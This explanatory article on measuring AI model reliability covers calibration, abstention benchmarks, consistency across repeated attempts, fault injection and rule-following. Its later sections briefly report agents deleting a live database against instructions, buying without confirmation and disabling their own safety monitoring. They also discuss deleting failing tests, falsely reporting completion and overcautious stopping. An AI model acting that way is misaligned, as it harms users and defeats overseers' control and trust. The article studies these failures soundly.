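Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in bin $b$, $\bar{y}_b$ is the share that are right and $\bar{c}_b$ is their average confidence. For example, a model might give 60 answers with 90 per cent confidence and get 80 per cent of them right, and give 40 answers with 60 per cent confidence and get 55 per cent of them right. The result is 0.08, which means its confidence is off by 8 percentage points on average.

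With a calibrated model, the provider can plot a curve of the error rate against the share of questions answered. The next table gives points on such a curve for 1,000 invented questions, split into five equal groups with confidences of 99, 95, 80, 60 and 30 per cent.

| Lowest confidence answered | Questions answered | Wrong, of those answered | Right answers withheld | Score with a penalty of 3 |
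|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 100% | 27% | 0 | −88 |
| 60% | 80% | 17% | 60 | 272 |
| 80% | 60% | 9% | 180 | 392 |
| 95% | 40% | 3% | 340 | 352 |
| 99% | 20% | 1% | 530 | 192 |

The model scores highest when it answers only the groups above 75 per cent, as the rule predicts. It then gets 9 per cent of its answers wrong, less than the 25 per cent the limit would allow, because it is much more than 75 per cent sure of most of them. If it were overconfident and reported 80 per cent confidence for the group it gets right only 60 per cent of the time, it would answer those questions too, and its score would fall from 392 to 272.

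To decide which questions a model should decline, the provider needs its confidence to be well calibrated and also higher for right answers than for wrong ones. A model that reported 73 per cent confidence for all of these questions would be almost perfectly calibrated, since it gets 728 of the 1,000 right, but its confidence wouldn't help the provider choose which ones it should decline. The AUROC measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, and it is used in the same way for sepsis scores.

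Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measured both properties in 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. After each task, they asked the model how confident it was. Calibration had improved noticeably in recent models, especially Anthropic's. The ability to separate successes from failures had generally improved on customer-service tasks but not on general research tasks, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. A confidence threshold may therefore work well for customer service and poorly for open-ended research, even with the same model.

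### Questions nobody could answer

A model may also need to decline because the question has no definite answer. If a vet prescribes 5 milligrams of a drug per kilogram of body weight, nobody can calculate a dog's dose without knowing its weight.

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) uses more than 35,000 questions from 20 data sets to test whether language models abstain when they should. Some questions have no known answer, rest on a false premise or ask about events after the model's training. Others depend on personal opinion, lack a necessary fact or leave the user's intention unclear. For three sets of mathematics and science problems, the researchers paired each original with a copy that omits the information before the final question, to test whether a model distinguishes between them. A second language model judged whether each response was an abstention,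 and it agreed with human labels on 88 per cent of a sample.

The researchers tested 20 models. Size made almost no difference, and Meta's Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters was hardly better at declining than the version with 8 billion. Training for step-by-step reasoning made models worse at declining. When they should have abstained, two reasoning models did so 24 per cent less on average than the ordinary models they came from, although they solved more of the answerable problems. The reasoning models often invented a fact that was missing from the question. Raising one model's reasoning limit from 512 to 4,096 tokens (word fragments) improved its accuracy but left abstention unchanged or made it worse.

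Each pair shared the same underlying model, so the comparison isolates the effect of reasoning training well. But there were only two pairs, both now old, so the result doesn't show how often current models decline. The likely cause, training that rewards correct final answers but not justified refusals, could easily recur. Under such training, a model can only gain by inventing the dog's weight. Kirichenko and colleagues suggest including unanswerable problems in reasoning training.

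The models' written reasoning often contained doubts that were missing from their final answers. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise concludes that reasoning models can register internally that a problem is unsolvable and still fail to decline it. A provider might use those doubts as a warning signal, but they also appear when the question is answerable. When Kirichenko and colleagues judged the reasoning as well as the final answer, a larger share of the apparent abstentions were unnecessary. An instruction describing when to decline worked better, increasing abstention without significantly raising that share.

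### The price of declining

A model that declined every question would score perfectly on the unanswerable ones, so a provider also has to keep unnecessary refusals low. In the table of 1,000 questions, raising the limit from 80 to 95 per cent avoids 40 wrong answers but withholds 160 right ones. That is worthwhile only if a wrong answer is more than four times as bad as a right one is good.

Scoring a refusal as zero also assumes that it leaves the user no worse off. A dog owner who gets no help may guess the dose. A more useful fallback is to explain that the dose is 5 milligrams per kilogram of body weight and ask what the dog weighs. Kirichenko and colleagues count such partial answers as abstentions, since the model hasn't given a definite answer it can't support.

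Another fallback is to pass the question to a person. At a limit of 80 per cent, the model in the table would refer 400 of its 1,000 questions to people, and a company without enough staff would soon have a queue like Waymo's in the San Francisco blackout.

### Eight successes in a row

An agent is a language model that uses tools to carry out a task, such as changing a booking or issuing a refund. Its mistakes can be harder to reverse than a wrong answer, and a single success rate reveals little about them. If an agent succeeds in 90 per cent of attempts and the attempts are independent, its chance of eight successes in a row is

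$$0.9^8 \approx 0.43$$

This measure is called pass^8, or pass^k for $k$ attempts. The same arithmetic applies to the steps within a task. If an agent must complete 20 steps and has a 99 per cent chance of getting each one right, it has an 82 per cent chance of getting them all right, although it may notice and correct some of its mistakes.

The pass^8 of 43 per cent holds only if the agent is equally likely to fail at every task. One agent might succeed 90 per cent of the time at each of 100 tasks, while another always succeeds at 90 of them and always fails at the other 10. Both succeed 90 per cent of the time overall, but the second also has a pass^8 of 90 per cent. The second agent is much easier to use safely, because the company can give those 10 tasks to its staff.

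Rabanser and colleagues measure this difference with an outcome consistency score:

$$C_{out} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(2\hat{p}_t - 1)^2$$

where $T$ is the number of tasks and $\hat{p}_t$ is the share of attempts at task $t$ that succeed. The second agent scores 1, since it always gets the same result. The first has a true score of 0.64. With five attempts per task, the number the researchers used, it would score about 0.71 on average, because a few attempts can agree by luck.

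They ran the models on 165 general research tasks and 26 airline customer-service tasks. The customer-service benchmark originally had 50 tasks, but earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24. Outcome consistency was low for all the models, so agents that could solve a task often failed to solve it again. The agents tended to choose the same kinds of action each time but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because a larger model can find more ways to approach a task.

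### Breaking the tools on purpose

An agent also depends on tools that can fail. Testers can simulate these failures by placing a program between the agent and its tools. The program returns an error or altered data instead of the real reply for a chosen share of calls, much as testers of image models add fog to clear pictures.

In *ReliabilityBench*, Gupta (2026) sorts such faults partly by whether retrying can help. Retrying can succeed after a timeout, a dropped connection or a temporary limit on the number of calls, but it can't fix outdated data or a change in the tool's data format. Outdated data, such as yesterday's ticket price, is especially dangerous because the reply looks normal and the agent gets no error message.

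The benchmark has 20 tasks in scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping. A program checks the final state of the database, for instance whether the right passenger has a confirmed reservation, so an agent can't pass just by reporting success. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, rewording the instructions and adding distractions lowered the pass rate from 96.9 to 88.1 per cent. Gupta also tested each fault separately.

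| Fault | Attempts passed, out of 80 |
|---|---|
| Timeouts | 79 |
| Incomplete replies | 78 |
| Several kinds mixed | 77 |
| Limits on the number of calls | 75 |

Gupta concludes that limits on calls do the most damage, and reports that some agents abandoned the task instead of waiting. The explanation is plausible, but the best and worst rows differ by only four attempts. Even if all four rows were equally hard for the agents, chance would produce a gap at least that large more than 40 per cent of the time. Gupta also claims that single-attempt scores overstate reliability by 20 to 40 per cent. The results by type of task show a smaller effect, with success falling at most from 87.5 per cent for one attempt to 75 per cent for two in a row. The models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, are old, so the benchmark's design is more useful than its scores.

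Rabanser and colleagues tested newer models on more tasks. They made tool calls fail with a probability of 20 per cent, changed details such as date formats and field names, and separately rephrased each instruction in five ways. The score for each kind of disturbance is the model's accuracy with it divided by its accuracy without it, capped at 1. Most models scored close to 1 with faulty tools and changed formats, but rephrased instructions still lowered the accuracy of many of them.

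A good ratio can hide poor absolute performance, as with relative corruption error for images. An agent whose success rate falls from 40 to 38 per cent scores 0.95, which is higher than the 0.90 scored by an agent that falls from 90 to 81 per cent.

The paper mainly concludes that reliability improved only slightly over 24 months of model releases, while accuracy rose much faster. This conclusion depends partly on how the overall score is weighted. Getting the same result each time makes up a ninth of the score, while taking a similar route and using similar resources together make up two-ninths. An agent that always finishes the job but finds a different valid route each time therefore loses points. That may be fair for a bank that has to audit each step, but a customer waiting for a refund doesn't care about the route. The low outcome consistency is a more serious finding because it doesn't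 depend on this weighting.

The overall score leaves out safety because an average could hide rare disasters. On the customer-service tasks, the newest models broke far fewer rules than older ones, and the most common violation in every model was a wrong charge or refund. Pan and colleagues add that testers should examine everything an agent does during a task, because its reliability depends on more than the final result. For example, an agent could reach the correct final balance but look at another customer's account along the way.

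### Acceptance criteria for a broken tool

A test that injects faults needs a standard for passing. AWS's *AGENTREL06-BP03 Regularly test degraded system performance*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, asks developers to write down, for each fault, which fallback should start, how much loss of function is acceptable and how long recovery may take. Without these, according to AWS, the experiment is only "an interesting demo". The guidance gives no example figures, but a developer might write these for an airline's customer-service agent.

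| Criterion | Entry for a refund tool that times out for 20 minutes |
|---|---|
| Expected fallback | After 3 attempts within a minute, the agent puts the request in a queue for staff and tells the customer that the refund is not yet confirmed |
| Permitted loss | Refunds may wait; at least 95% of booking changes still succeed; no customer receives two refunds or a false confirmation |
| Recovery time | New refunds work within 5 minutes of the tool's return; the queue is empty within an hour |

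The ban on double refunds makes it risky to retry after a timeout, because the agent can't tell whether the payment went through. If the tool has paid 20 of 200 refunds but its replies got lost, an agent that tries again pays 20 customers twice. The developer can prevent this by giving each refund a unique number, so that the payment system ignores repeats. The test therefore has to include lost replies as well as calls that never arrived.

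Staff must check the queue against the payment records for the same reason. A short test with no double refunds is also weak evidence because, under the rule of three, it takes 3,000 independent refunds with no doubles to show that the double-refund rate is below 1 in 1,000.

AWS recommends running such experiments at least monthly, outside the live service, and blocking a release that fails them. It also recommends quarterly exercises in which staff practise responding to a failure. For the airline, an exercise would show whether anyone can empty the refund queue in an hour.

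### Failing a task instead of breaking a rule

Sometimes every tool works but the agent can't finish the task within its rules. THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) reports that a model must then fail the task rather than work around the rules, under Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, a draft released for public consultation in September 2026. Revell's *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (2026) says the 37-page code is meant to guide model development from 2027. Microsoft had not yet used it in training, so nobody knows how well a model would follow it.

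Agents from several companies have acted when they should have stopped. Rabanser and colleagues cite a Replit programming assistant that deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it, and an OpenAI agent that made a purchase without the user's confirmation. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

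The scoring rule is a sensible way to set how confident an agent must be before it takes an action it has permission to take. Suppose that finishing a task saves a worker 10 minutes, while deleting the wrong records takes 20 hours to repair. The harm is 120 times the benefit, so the agent should delete the records only if it is more than 99.2 per cent sure they are the right ones. The same calculation is a poor basis for exceptions to a rule, because the agent would be relying on its own confidence, and the evidence that agents can predict their own failures is mixed. A failed task is also usually visible and someone can finish it later, but a disabled monitor, and whatever happens after it, may go unnoticed.

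Deciding what counts as working around a rule is difficult. An agent that switches to a second approved search tool when the first times out is using a fallback, but borrowing a colleague's password breaks a rule. Permissions don't settle every case. A programming agent that is allowed to edit test files still defeats the purpose of its task if it deletes a failing test so that the remaining tests pass. Developers have to write such cases down, and they will miss some.

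A strict rule can also make agents stop too soon. Testers can measure both this risk and the risk of failing to stop by preparing tasks in pairs, as *AbstentionBench* does with its mathematics problems. In one version the agent has a permitted way to finish, and in the other the testers have removed it. The following results for two agents are invented.

| | Persistent agent | Cautious agent |
|---|---|---|
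| Finishes when a permitted way exists | 95% | 70% |
| Breaks a rule when none exists | 20% | 1% |
| Finished, out of 10,000 real tasks | 9,025 | 6,650 |
| Rule violations, out of 10,000 real tasks | 100 | 5 |

The last two rows apply if 5 per cent of real tasks have no permitted solution and the agents break rules only on those. The cautious agent gives up 25 finished tasks for each violation it avoids. That loss is too great if the violations are emails over the company's length limit, but worth accepting if they are deleted databases. A company could therefore use the persistent agent where it has made serious violations technically impossible, for example by giving the agent a copy of the database, and use the cautious agent elsewhere.

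### An acceptable partial result

An agent that stops can still leave the user with an acceptable partial result. Suppose it has to book a flight, a hotel and a hire car, and the car company rejects the payment card. The agent might put the flight and hotel on hold and tell the user clearly that there is no car yet. A non-refundable flight to a city with no available hotel rooms would be worse than no booking. The agent should therefore wait to take steps it can't undo until the other parts are certain. The travel tools in Gupta's benchmark allow this, since placing a temporary hold on a flight and confirming the booking are separate actions.

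An agent's report to the user matters as much as its work. A programmer can use code that passes nine of ten tests if the agent identifies the one that fails, but if the agent reports that all ten pass, the programmer may release the faulty code to customers.

A benchmark that records only success or failure gives zero to both an honest partial result and a false report of completion, so it rewards agents for bluffing just as ordinary tests reward models for guessing. Testers could instead give 1 point for a finished task, 0 for an honest stop and −3 for a false report of completion. An agent should then report a task as finished only if it is more than 75 per cent sure, the same threshold as for a single answer. If an honest partial result earns half a point, the threshold rises to 87.5 per cent. If it earned 0.9 points, the threshold would be 97.5 per cent, and agents would report much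 of their finished work as incomplete.
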